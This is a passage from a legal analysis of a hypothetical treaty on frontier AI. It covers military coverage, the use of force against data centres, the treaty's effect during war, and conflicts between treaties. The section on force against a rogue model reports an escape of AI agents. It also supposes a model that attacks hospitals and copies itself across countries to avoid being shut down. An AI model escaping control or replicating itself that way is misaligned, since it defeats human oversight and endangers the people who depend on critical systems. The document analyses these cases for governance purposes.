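The Convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The example treaty's supporters should therefore negotiate outside the Convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and produced strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined them. Their absence would be a much bigger problem for a treaty on frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

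### Exclude the military, include it, or preserve humanitarian law

Drafters could leave military AI out of the treaty, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does by excluding matters of national defence. Exclusion makes it easier for governments to join, but it would badly weaken a limit on training. A model can escape from an army's data centre as easily as from a company's, and a government could avoid the limit by calling a commercial project military.

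The example treaty covers military AI developers, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers armed forces. The convention bans chemical weapons for armed forces and lets international inspectors into military sites, which shows that great powers will sometimes accept such inspections. However, by the time they agreed to it, they largely no longer thought they needed chemical weapons, whereas they do think they need AI.

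Drafters could also add a clause preserving humanitarian law. Article 43 of the 2006 convention on enforced disappearance, for example, makes the convention "without prejudice" to humanitarian law. A similar clause would stop a government from arguing that a training licence makes a weapon lawful, or that the AI treaty has replaced the duty to review the weapon. The example treaty can include this clause and still cover the military, and it should do both.

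A clause preserving humanitarian law needs careful wording. The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings has such a clause, but the convention also exempts the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict where humanitarian law governs them. If drafters copied that exemption, it might free armed forces from the compute threshold during a war, when they would be most tempted to exceed it.

### Could states bomb an unlicensed data centre?

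Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI want governments to be ready to use force. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that violates a global ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, at first with cyberattacks and possibly later with missiles.

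Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. An AI treaty could not add another, because the Charter prevails over other treaties.

Suppose State C has not joined the example treaty and begins a training run far above the threshold. State A proposes to destroy the data centre with a missile.

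State C is not a party to the treaty, so it has not broken it. Even if it had, the breach would not justify the strike, because countermeasures may not involve force. State A would have to rely on self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, also claim a right to act against an imminent attack. The classic test, from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate. State A could not meet this test by showing that the model might become dangerous in a year.

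The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel said it was preventing Iraq from building a bomb, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. Later practice is less clear. The Council did not condemn Israel and the United States for bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but the United States can veto any such resolution, so the Council's silence is poor evidence that the strikes were lawful. State A would have a weaker case than the attackers had in 1981 or 2025, because a reactor's military use is much easier to identify than a model's.

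The **Security Council** could authorise a strike if it found a threat to the peace. It has interpreted that term broadly enough to cover the 2014 Ebola outbreak, so an AI training run that might get out of control could qualify. The Council would normally try sanctions first. As permanent members, the United States and China would veto the use of force against themselves and probably against their close allies.

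Sabotage by malware could raise the same problem. Many governments consider a cyber operation a use of force if it causes physical destruction comparable to a bomb's. Temporarily disabling the chips might not amount to force, but it could still violate State C's sovereignty.

Even if State A had a lawful reason to use force, such as self-defence, humanitarian law would still restrict what it could attack. A commercial data centre, licensed or not, is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, so State A could violate humanitarian law by attacking one.

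### Force against a rogue model

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell far short of an armed attack, but it raises the question of what a state could do about a model that nobody controls.

If the model in the example incident is still attacking from a data centre in State A, State B has a better argument for self-defence than State A had against State C. The ICJ looks at the scale and effects of force to judge whether it amounts to an armed attack, and deaths across a hospital system might be enough.

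It is unclear, though, whether there can be an armed attack when nobody ordered it. Since 2001 the United States and some other governments have claimed a right to strike terrorist groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Mexico and Brazil, among others, have objected to that doctrine. Applying it to an AI model would extend it further, because a terrorist group at least consists of people who intend to attack.

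State B would also have to show that force was necessary. If State A can cut the power to the data centre, bombing it is unnecessary. If the model has already copied itself to servers in a dozen countries, destroying one building will not stop the attack.

State B should therefore first ask State A to shut the model down or to let State B's engineers do it. A state can consent to foreign help on its territory, and State A would have little reason to protect a model that its developer could not control. The example treaty would help more if its notice clause also required a party to shut down such a model promptly when another party asked.

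## Would an AI treaty stay in force during a war between its parties?

Most of an AI treaty would probably stay legally in force during a war between its parties. Under articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2011, war does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. If two parties to the example treaty fought each other, both would probably still have to license large training runs, but inspections between them would probably stop. The example treaty does not mention war, so each government could argue for whatever answer suited it. Adding a few sentences about war to the treaty could prevent much of that argument.

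### How the old rule changed

In 1817 an English admiralty judge wrote that treaties are perishable and that their obligations "are dissipated by the first hostility". Later courts reached different results on two rights in the Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States, which let each country's subjects enter the other freely and keep land there. An English court held in 1830 that the right to keep land had survived the War of 1812, and the US Supreme Court held in 1929 that the war had ended the right of entry.

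The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) sets out the modern position. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend treaties, either between enemies or between a state at war and a state at peace. The Institute of International Law adopted a similar rule in *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985). The Commission chose not to presume that every treaty continues, because it was not sure that such a presumption reflected existing law.

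The articles are not a treaty, and governments have not agreed to turn them into one. The General Assembly took note of them in December 2011 and left their final form for later, according to *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a UN note by Caflisch, the lawyer who led the last stage of the project. In 2014 some governments suggested a working group and thought the articles could become a convention (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*). In 2017 delegates were still debating whether civil wars should have the same effect on treaties as wars between states (United Nations, *Sixth Committee Delegates Question Differences between Effects of Domestic, International Armed Conflict*).

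It is also unclear how far the articles reflect customary international law. Ackermann (2013) calls them arguably the most authoritative instrument on the subject, but finds the customary rules "elusive" because state practice is inconsistent and scholars disagree. A court would probably still start from the articles because there is no better source.

### Working through the articles

Suppose State A and State B have joined the example treaty, and State A invades State B. State D, another party to the treaty, stays out of the war.

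A lawyer would look first for a clause on war, because Article 4 gives effect to any such clause. The example treaty has none. Its military coverage clause applies the treaty to armies, but armies also train models in peacetime, so the clause does not establish whether the treaty stays in force during a war.

Under Article 5, the next step is ordinary treaty interpretation. State D could argue that the treaty exists to prevent dangerous training runs, which are no safer during a war and could harm countries that are not fighting. State A could answer that inspections require some trust between governments. The Commission left the parties' intentions out of Article 5, partly because treaty drafters rarely indicate what they want to happen in a war.

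If interpreting the treaty does not settle the question, the answer under Article 6 depends on the treaty's subject matter, purpose, content and number of parties, and on the war's scale, intensity, duration and territorial extent. A two-week border clash would hardly justify suspending any part of the treaty. A long war for national survival might, but the Commission thought that the effect on a treaty with many parties outside the war should be limited.

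State A has only one set of training runs, so it cannot limit them for State D's benefit while exceeding the limit against State B. As long as the licensing clause binds State A towards State D, suspending it towards State B achieves almost nothing.

### Is it one of the treaties that usually survive?

Article 7 refers to an annex of twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, in whole or in part. The list creates only a presumption, which a state can rebut. Arms control, the closest match for the example treaty, is not on it, and the commentary gives arms control no category of its own. Supporters of the treaty would have to fit it into another one:

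- **The law of armed conflict.** These treaties plainly continue, since they were written for war. The example treaty limits what states may build, not how they fight, so it fits badly.
- **Permanent regimes.** This category covers boundaries, permanent neutrality and exceptional rights of access to a state's territory. An inspector's right to enter a data centre sounds similar, but it lasts only as long as the treaty does, whereas the category concerns rights meant to be permanent.
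- **Multilateral law-making treaties.** The licensing clause fits here best, because it sets general rules for the parties' future conduct. But most of the practice concerns "non-political" treaties on subjects such as health and the post. Even for those, the American view in 1948 was that war stopped enemies from carrying them out towards each other, while leaving them in force with neutral countries.
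- **Treaties that create international organisations.** If the parties set up an inspection agency, its founding provisions would probably survive. Its inspectors might still be unable to work in a country at war.

The annex therefore gives the licensing clause some support and the inspection clause rather little. The likely result for each clause is as follows:

| Clause | Between State A and State B | Between either of them and State D |
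|---|---|---|
| Licences | Probably continue, because each government licenses its own developers | Continue |
| Inspection | Probably stops | Could continue with inspectors from neutral countries |
| Supply ban | Continues, because it concerns sales to non-parties | Continues |
| Notice | Direct contact may stop, but State D could pass on warnings | Continues |
| Military coverage | The most disputed, especially by the state defending itself | Probably continues, unless it conflicts with self-defence |

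Even if State A lawfully suspended the notice clause, Article 10 would preserve any duty State A had under customary international law. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ based the duty to warn of a known danger partly on considerations of humanity that it called "even more exacting in peace than in war". This implies that those considerations still apply in war, though State A would not have to warn State B about its own lawful attacks.

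### Keeping the licences and dropping the inspections

Under Article 11, suspension normally affects the whole treaty. A state may suspend individual clauses only if they can operate separately, they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust.

Licensing can operate without foreign inspectors, since a ministry can review a training run by itself. But State B may have consented to limits on its own models only because it could check State A's. If so, State A could not drop inspections and hold State B to the rest of the treaty.

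States can avoid this in two ways. Under Article 8, enemies can agree to suspend or change part of a treaty, as they sometimes agree to exchange prisoners. Under Article 14, a state acting in self-defence may also suspend a treaty "in whole or in part", but only as far as the treaty is incompatible with defending itself.

State B could make a good case under Article 14 for suspending inspections, because a leaked report might reveal to State A which data centres to bomb. Suspending the licensing clause would be harder to justify. But if State B wanted a very large model to defend its power grid against State A's cyberattacks, its government could simply license its own army, because the example treaty requires a licence but lists no conditions for granting one. State A could use the same gap to license whatever it liked, so careless licensing may be a bigger danger in wartime than open suspension.

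### Notice, aggression and the end of the war

A government that wants to suspend the treaty must notify the other parties or the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records. Under Article 9, other parties may object within a reasonable time, and the governments must then try to settle the dispute peacefully. Without notification, the treaty continues. A government can also lose the right to suspend by behaving as if the treaty still applied, for instance by admitting inspectors for a year after it understood how the war affected the treaty.

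Article 15 bars an aggressor from suspending or leaving a treaty because of the war it started if it would benefit from doing so. State A would benefit from escaping limits on military AI. But according to the Commission, applying this bar depends procedurally on the Security Council finding that State A is the aggressor. The United States and China could each veto that finding, so the bar is weakest against them.

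After the war, a suspended treaty can resume once the reasons for suspending it have gone, while a terminated one needs a new agreement. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy, for example, gave each Allied power six months to list the earlier treaties it wanted to revive. Resuming an AI treaty would be less satisfactory than resuming most others. If State A trained an enormous model during the suspension, it could keep the model afterwards, because the example treaty restricts only training.

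### Other grounds for suspension

Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open how war affects a treaty. The Convention does contain general grounds for suspending a treaty, and Article 18 of the ILC's articles preserves them.

**Material breach** means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or repudiating the treaty without justification. A secret, unlicensed training run would qualify, but State A's invasion does not, because it breaches the UN Charter rather than the AI treaty. Normally only a specially affected party can respond alone, by suspending the treaty between itself and the offender. But if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. This rule was drafted with disarmament in mind and suits AI well, though it also means that one exposed violation could lead every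 other party to suspend the treaty.

**Impossibility** requires the loss of something indispensable to performing the treaty. For example, a data centre cannot be inspected after a missile destroys it. A temporary obstacle, such as fighting on the only road to the data centre, justifies suspension only while it lasts. In both situations, a government could still issue licences.

**Fundamental change of circumstances** is the ground governments find most tempting. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. The international lawyer Robert Kolb writes in *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Articles of War, 2026) that no international tribunal has found these conditions met since the Vienna Convention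 entered into force.

### What states have done

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, so it would be pointless if war suspended it. Many parties reserved the right to stop observing it towards an enemy that broke it first. Italy, Ethiopia, Iraq and Iran were all parties to the protocol when Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. In 1988 the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war as contrary to the protocol, which shows that it considered the ban still in force.

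Fear of retaliation also helped to keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War. That deterrent would work less well for a limit on AI training, because training is harder to detect than a gas attack. A government may never learn that its enemy has trained a model above the threshold.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty, citing American hostility toward Russia and support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but withheld much of its own data in response. The treaty expired in February 2026.

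The United States and Russia were not at war with each other, so New START is not a direct precedent. Still, it shows a government keeping a limit while ending inspections, which could also happen under the example treaty. American satellites could still monitor Russian missile silos and bomber bases. Satellites could also find a large data centre, but their images would not show whether its chips were training a frontier model or serving ordinary customers.

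### Ukraine and the landmine ban

The most direct test came in July 2025, when Ukraine announced it was suspending the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. Russia has never joined the convention and has used these mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign ministry complained that the convention limited the country's ability to defend itself (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*).

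Ukraine first planned to withdraw. But under Article 20 of the convention, a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Parliament therefore chose to suspend the convention instead, an option the convention does not mention, and cited a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that when it joined, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

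Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that the convention applies "under any circumstances", and that Ukraine could have foreseen some war even if it did not foresee this one. It also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out pleading changed circumstances because of a war. The argument from the convention's wording is strong, but the Article 73 argument is weaker because that article leaves the question open. Kolb thinks the plea is uncertain but not hopeless, since the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. But he concludes that Ukraine could not suspend the convention immediately by its own decision.

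*States Parties Affirm*, published by Norwegian People's Aid, lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. In December 2025 the parties adopted a report concluding that the convention does not permit suspension, and they urged Ukraine to keep engaging "as a State Party".

Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity in Articles of War's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), point out that such a meeting has no power to rule on violations. They add that Ukraine had warned the other parties for years about facing an aggressor that had not joined the convention, and that it got no answer. Their point about enforcement is fair and would also apply to the example treaty, which has no clause on disputes.

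Ukraine would have had a better case against the example treaty than against the mine ban. The Commission thinks that self-defence does not override provisions designed for armed conflict. A ban on using mines is clearly such a provision, but a limit on training AI is one only if its drafters say so.

### Inspecting in the middle of a war

A government is most tempted to break a limit on AI when it thinks it might win a war with a better model. Inspectors are also least able to catch violations then, because they may be unable to travel safely and the government can call almost any of their requests a threat to military secrecy.

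Nuclear inspectors can have access during a war but can easily lose it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant since September 2022, although Russian forces occupy the plant and there has been fighting nearby. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, but it remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

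Inspectors could do some of their work remotely if the parties installed tamper-resistant devices in peacetime to record how much computation AI chips perform. The records would have to survive until someone could read them. A government might also worry that its enemy would use the remote connection to break in.

### Wording that would settle it in advance

The drafters could avoid most of these disputes with a clause such as this:

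> 1. This treaty applies at all times, including during armed conflict.
> 2. During an armed conflict, only nationals of states not involved in it may carry out inspections.
> 3. A party may postpone an inspection only while fighting makes it unsafe, and must preserve all computation records until the inspection takes place.
> 4. Suspending or postponing inspections does not suspend any other obligation.
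> 5. Within 90 days of the end of the conflict, each party must declare every model it trained above the compute threshold during the conflict.

The parties should also agree on safety conditions for granting a licence, so that a government at war could not automatically approve its own army's projects.

Withdrawal is harder to settle. The example treaty has no withdrawal clause, and under the Vienna Convention a party to such a treaty can usually leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Copying the landmine convention's withdrawal rule would keep a state at war bound until the war ended. Kolb worries that this kind of rule may discourage governments from joining. It also gives them a reason to leave before a war starts, and Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all withdrew from the landmine convention while at peace.

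As a compromise, an AI treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose ban applies in war but which lets a party leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period would need to be longer, because a large training run can take months and the other parties would want time to respond before it finished. A year seems reasonable, though a government that expects to lose a war within weeks may not wait.

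## Which rule prevails when treaties that cover AI conflict?

Another agreement may forbid what the example treaty requires. No general rule ranks AI treaties above or below trade agreements. If the same states have joined both, the later treaty usually prevails. If a state has joined both but with different partners, it may owe incompatible duties to different countries and have to break one of them. An AI treaty would probably leave the customary no-harm rule in place, even between its own parties.

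### What counts as a conflict

Under the narrow definition, two rules conflict only if a state cannot obey both. If no exception applies, the example treaty's supply ban conflicts under this definition with the WTO's rule against export bans, because State A cannot both allow and block chip sales to State C. Under the broad definition, two rules also conflict if obeying one frustrates the purpose of the other. Suppose State A has promised in a development agreement to help poorer countries get more computing power. It can obey both agreements by helping only countries that have joined the example treaty, but the supply ban would frustrate much of the development agreement's purpose.

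The definition of conflict matters because a later treaty overrides an earlier one only where they conflict. In its climate opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the ICJ used the narrow definition for this purpose. It held that a later obligation replaces an earlier one only if a state cannot comply with both, and that two treaties do not conflict merely because they regulate the same subject.

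### Fragmentation

Fragmentation is lawyers' term for the division of international law into specialised fields, such as trade law and human rights law, each with its own treaties, institutions and experts. The International Law Commission set up a study group on the problem in 2002. *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), which contains the group's 42 conclusions, attributes fragmentation to the way states make treaties. Different groups of states negotiate treaties to solve particular problems, and nobody coordinates the results.

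The study group did not regard this as a mistake, because states often create a new field of law in order to depart from the old rules. It also thought that lawyers could manage most conflicts with existing techniques, since nearly all the specialised fields rely on treaties and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to them all.

The conclusions are not binding. According to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2013), the ILC only "took note" of them, and meant them to be read with a much longer study by the group's chairman. That study defined conflict broadly, as the trade-law post *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006) observed. The group also set aside the question of which court should decide when several could hear the same dispute, which may be the harder problem for AI.

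### Reading the treaties together

Before deciding which rule prevails, judges try to interpret the two rules so that a state can obey both. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires them to consider other relevant rules of international law that apply between "the parties". For example, if a trade agreement lets regulators see source code for an "inspection", a trade panel could decide that the word includes inspections under the example treaty. The ILC's study group thought that judges may also consider later legal and technical developments when a treaty uses a general or evolving term. An old exception for public safety could therefore cover dangers from AI that its drafters did not foresee.

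Lawyers disagree about who "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) are. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina about European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The Europeans cited a UN treaty on the safety of such organisms, which the United States had not joined. The panel held that it had to consider an outside treaty only if every WTO member was a party to it. Under the test proposed in the ILC's longer study, it would be enough that the states in the dispute had joined the treaty. The group's conclusions are vaguer, and describe another treaty as "of particular relevance" when the parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined the other one.

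On the WTO panel's view, the example treaty would be almost useless for interpreting WTO law, because a single WTO member that had not joined the treaty would exclude it. The ILC's view is more sensible, because the panel's view lets judges draw on less of the rest of international law as a trade agreement gains members. But neither view would help State A in a dispute with State C, which has not joined the AI treaty.

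Interpretation cannot resolve every conflict. If a trade agreement plainly forbids State A from showing code to foreign inspectors, a judge cannot read it as permitting the disclosure.

### Conflict clauses and the later treaty

If the treaties remain incompatible, a judge looks for a conflict clause, in which the drafters state which treaty gives way. Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention gives effect to such clauses. The example treaty does not have one.

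The next step is to apply the later-treaty rule, or *lex posterior*. Under Article 30(3), if all the parties to an earlier treaty have also joined a later one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. The reasoning is that the same states have changed their minds.

That reasoning fails when the parties differ, because State A cannot change a treaty for a country that never agreed to the change. Under Article 30(4), the later treaty still prevails between states that have joined both. But between State A and a state that has joined only one of them, the treaty they share applies. State A may therefore have to do something for one country that it has promised another not to do. The ILC's study group concluded that no general rule determines which promise State A should keep. State A is legally responsible for breaking either one.

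The rule that the later treaty prevails is also weaker when the treaties belong to different fields. The study group thought the date matters most when treaties share institutions or have similar aims. If a trade agreement conflicted with an AI treaty, the group would expect states to accommodate both as far as possible without undermining anyone's rights.

Article 41 also lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. According to the trade-law post, the ILC accepted even agreements between some WTO members to restrict trade with one another. The example treaty's parties could therefore waive a source-code clause among themselves, but they could not take away State C's right to buy chips this way.

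### Special rules and higher rules

Under the principle of *lex specialis*, a more specific rule takes precedence over a general one on the same matter, but it does not always displace the general rule. In its nuclear weapons opinion, for example, the ICJ held that the human right not to be arbitrarily killed still applies in wartime, but that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary.

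The principle is much less helpful when each treaty is specific about something different. State A would argue that the example treaty is the special rule because it concerns inspections of frontier AI, while a country defending its software company would say the same of the trade agreement because it concerns source code. Both arguments are reasonable. The ILC's group also conceded that the choice between the more specific rule and the later one depends on the context.

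A few rules prevail whatever their date or subject. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter, including the duty to carry out binding Security Council decisions, override duties under any other agreement. In 1992 Libya asked the ICJ to protect its right, under an aviation treaty, to try two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Council ordered Libya to hand them over, and the Court refused to intervene because that order appeared to prevail over the treaty. A Council decision could likewise override the example treaty or a trade agreement.

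Peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, are rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and aggression. No rule specifically about AI has this status. If a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, the whole treaty is void, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not let the parties keep the provisions that don't conflict. If an AI treaty set up a licensing system for data centres and authorised aggression against countries with unlicensed ones, the licensing provisions would therefore be void too.

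### Would an AI treaty replace the no-harm rule?

A government that joined the example treaty might hope to have no duties concerning frontier AI beyond the treaty's five clauses. In *The International Court of Justice’s Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, Harrison identifies Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait among the governments that made a similar argument about climate change, claiming that the climate treaties were *lex specialis*. Saudi Arabia added that imposing duties beyond what states had agreed would undermine cooperation.

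The ICJ rejected the argument that the climate treaties exclude the customary duty to prevent harm. It applied a test from the ILC's commentary on state responsibility, under which a special rule excludes a general one only if there is "some actual inconsistency between them" or a discernible intention to exclude it. The Court found neither. States could comply with the treaties and the customary duty at the same time, and the preambles to two of the treaties referred to other rules of international law. The Court did not think that the careful compromise in the treaties showed an intention to exclude custom. The negotiators knew that other rules existed and could have excluded them expressly.

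The example treaty would probably leave custom in place for the same reasons. It does not mention custom, and State A can license large training runs while also taking reasonable care over smaller ones. That care matters because a model trained just below the compute threshold could still disable a hospital. The treaty's notice clause requires State A to warn only the other parties, but the customary no-harm rule, if it covers AI, might also require State A to warn State C about a flaw in its hospital software.

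Joining the treaty would still help State A in court. The ICJ held that a state's compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it substantially meets its customary duties. A non-party can meet those duties through equivalent cooperation, but it has to show that its policies meet them. If judges applied this to AI, State C would have to prove that its own system was careful enough, while State A could point to its licences and inspections. But a licence would be poor evidence if State A had granted it without checking anything, which the example treaty allows. The treaty would also need broad support before judges gave it similar weight to the climate treaties, the main one of which has 198 parties, as Harrison notes.

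Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, see the opinion as placing the Paris Agreement within a coherent legal order. That fairly describes the rules the Court examined, but those rules are largely compatible with one another. The Court mentioned that trade, investment and humanitarian law might also be relevant but did not try to reconcile them with the climate treaties. It rejected only the argument that the climate treaties exclude other law in general, so a particular clause could still displace a particular customary rule. For instance, the parties to the example treaty could agree on a fixed deadline for warnings between themselves.

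### The agreements and bodies already in place

The Council of Europe adopted its framework convention on AI on 17 May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the convention covers the whole life of an AI system and is open to countries outside Europe. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. For other private companies, each party chooses how to address the risks. The Dutch Treaty Database lists three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

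The convention would rarely conflict with the example treaty, because it leaves out most of what the example treaty regulates. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run could fall within any of these exclusions. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports complaints about the convention's loopholes and lack of enforcement.

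By October 2026 the convention's signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, and it was still the only one in late October. The convention needs five ratifications, three of which must come from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

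The EU's AI Act is a statute, not a treaty, but it applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. A developer in State A could therefore have to answer questions from both the EU and the example treaty's inspectors, and it could usually satisfy both. If EU law did prevent a member state from admitting inspectors, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would bar the state from citing that law, or any other internal law, as an excuse. Like the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Act excludes military and national security uses and most research before a model reaches the market.

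In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised coordination and wider access to AI, which could conflict with the example treaty's supply ban. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI cannot create conflicting duties, because neither can issue binding rules. Either could still publish a definition of a dangerous model that differs from the treaty's, and governments would cite whichever definition suited them.

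### An inspection request under two agreements

Suppose State A has joined both the example treaty and a digital trade agreement. State B, another party to the treaty, suspects that a company from State D has trained an unlicensed model in State A and asks for inspectors to read the company's training code. The trade agreement protects source code, and its exception for regulators does not cover international inspectors.

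State A should first look for a way to obey both agreements, such as offering the inspectors computation records instead of code. If the records are enough, there is no conflict in the narrow sense. But suppose the records look false and only the code would show what happened.

If **the same states have joined both agreements** and the AI treaty is later, State A should let the inspectors read the code. State D could object that trade and AI safety are different subjects, so the later-treaty rule does not apply, but this objection is weak because State D itself agreed in the AI treaty that inspectors may examine developers' code. The rest of the trade agreement remains in force, so State A still could not pass the code to a local rival.

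The result could be different if the states renewed the trade agreement a year after concluding the AI treaty and copied the old source-code clause into it, because the trade agreement would then be the later treaty. State B could reply that nobody meant to abolish inspections by renewing a trade agreement, and a tribunal might well agree, but the states could have avoided the argument.

If State A is in both agreements, but State B is only in the AI treaty and State D only in the trade agreement, State A has a duty to State B to show the code and a duty to State D to protect it. Unless an exception applies, State A will break one of the agreements. The law does not determine which, but State A may have more to lose by breaking the trade agreement. State D could take it to a trade panel and eventually raise tariffs, while the example AI treaty gives State B no court to go to. A cautious finance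 ministry would therefore advise refusing the inspection.

State D's panel would not necessarily balance the two agreements either, since its job is to apply the trade agreement. Courts tend to put their own treaties first. In Slivenko v. Latvia (2002), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia could not use an earlier agreement with Russia to limit the European Convention on Human Rights.

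### One AI organisation or many?

Conflicts like this one are an argument for giving a single body authority over AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined that idea in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?*, using the history of trade, environmental and other institutions. A central body would have more political weight than many small ones. Taking part would also cost less, which matters to poorer countries that cannot send experts to every meeting. If well designed, the body could coordinate policy and discourage forum shopping, where governments take an issue to whichever body they expect to agree with them.

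The case against a central institution is that large institutions are slow and can be hard to repair once they stop working. The first round of world trade talks in 1947 took months, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took more than seven years. A body that wants every country to join may also have to weaken its rules. Cihon and colleagues thought that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for now and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate bodies were managing to organise themselves.

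Later proposals divide along similar lines. *Global AI Governance* (Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi, 2024) favours strengthening the existing network of institutions, because rivalry between states makes a powerful new body unlikely. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates AI adequately. Governments would enforce its standards by restricting trade with uncertified countries.

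For frontier AI, there is a good case for centralising the compute threshold and the inspections. If two bodies counted computation differently, the same training run could be legal under one body's rules and illegal under the other's. The case for moving human rights complaints or weapons reviews into a new organisation is much weaker. Centralisation also wouldn't resolve State A's dilemma over the inspection, because the trade panel would still exist.

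### Drafting a way out

The ILC's study group advised states to settle likely conflicts in the treaty itself. It wanted conflict clauses to be clear, to refer to specific provisions and, where appropriate, to be linked to a way of settling disputes. Existing treaties offer several models:

- **Giving one treaty priority.** Article 104 of NAFTA listed several environmental agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, whose trade obligations "shall prevail to the extent of the inconsistency". A government with a choice of equally effective means had to use the one least inconsistent with NAFTA.
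- **Giving way unless the harm is serious.** The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity preserves rights under existing agreements, except where exercising them "would cause a serious damage or threat to biological diversity".
- **Avoiding the choice.** The preamble to the 2000 biosafety protocol states that the protocol does not change existing rights, and then that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".
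- **Letting some parties use their own rules.** Under Article 27 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, EU members apply EU rules among themselves, but "without prejudice to the object and purpose" of the convention.

The NAFTA model is the best one for inspections because officials can tell in advance which rule to follow. The biodiversity model would work less well, even though it seems to suit a dangerous technology, because State A and State D would disagree about whether the threat was serious, which would probably delay the inspection. The biosafety wording helped negotiators finish but left the conflict unresolved. The Council of Europe's approach could suit a group of countries with stricter AI rules than the treaty requires, but it would be dangerous if a group could use it to inspect its own members less than the treaty requires.

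The example treaty could adapt the NAFTA clause as follows:

> 1. Between parties to this treaty, the inspection clause prevails over any restriction on access to source code in another agreement, to the extent of the inconsistency.
> 2. If several methods of inspection would be equally effective, inspectors must use the one least inconsistent with the other agreement.
> 3. This treaty does not reduce any duty under customary international law or international humanitarian law.
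> 4. An arbitral panel must decide any dispute about this clause.

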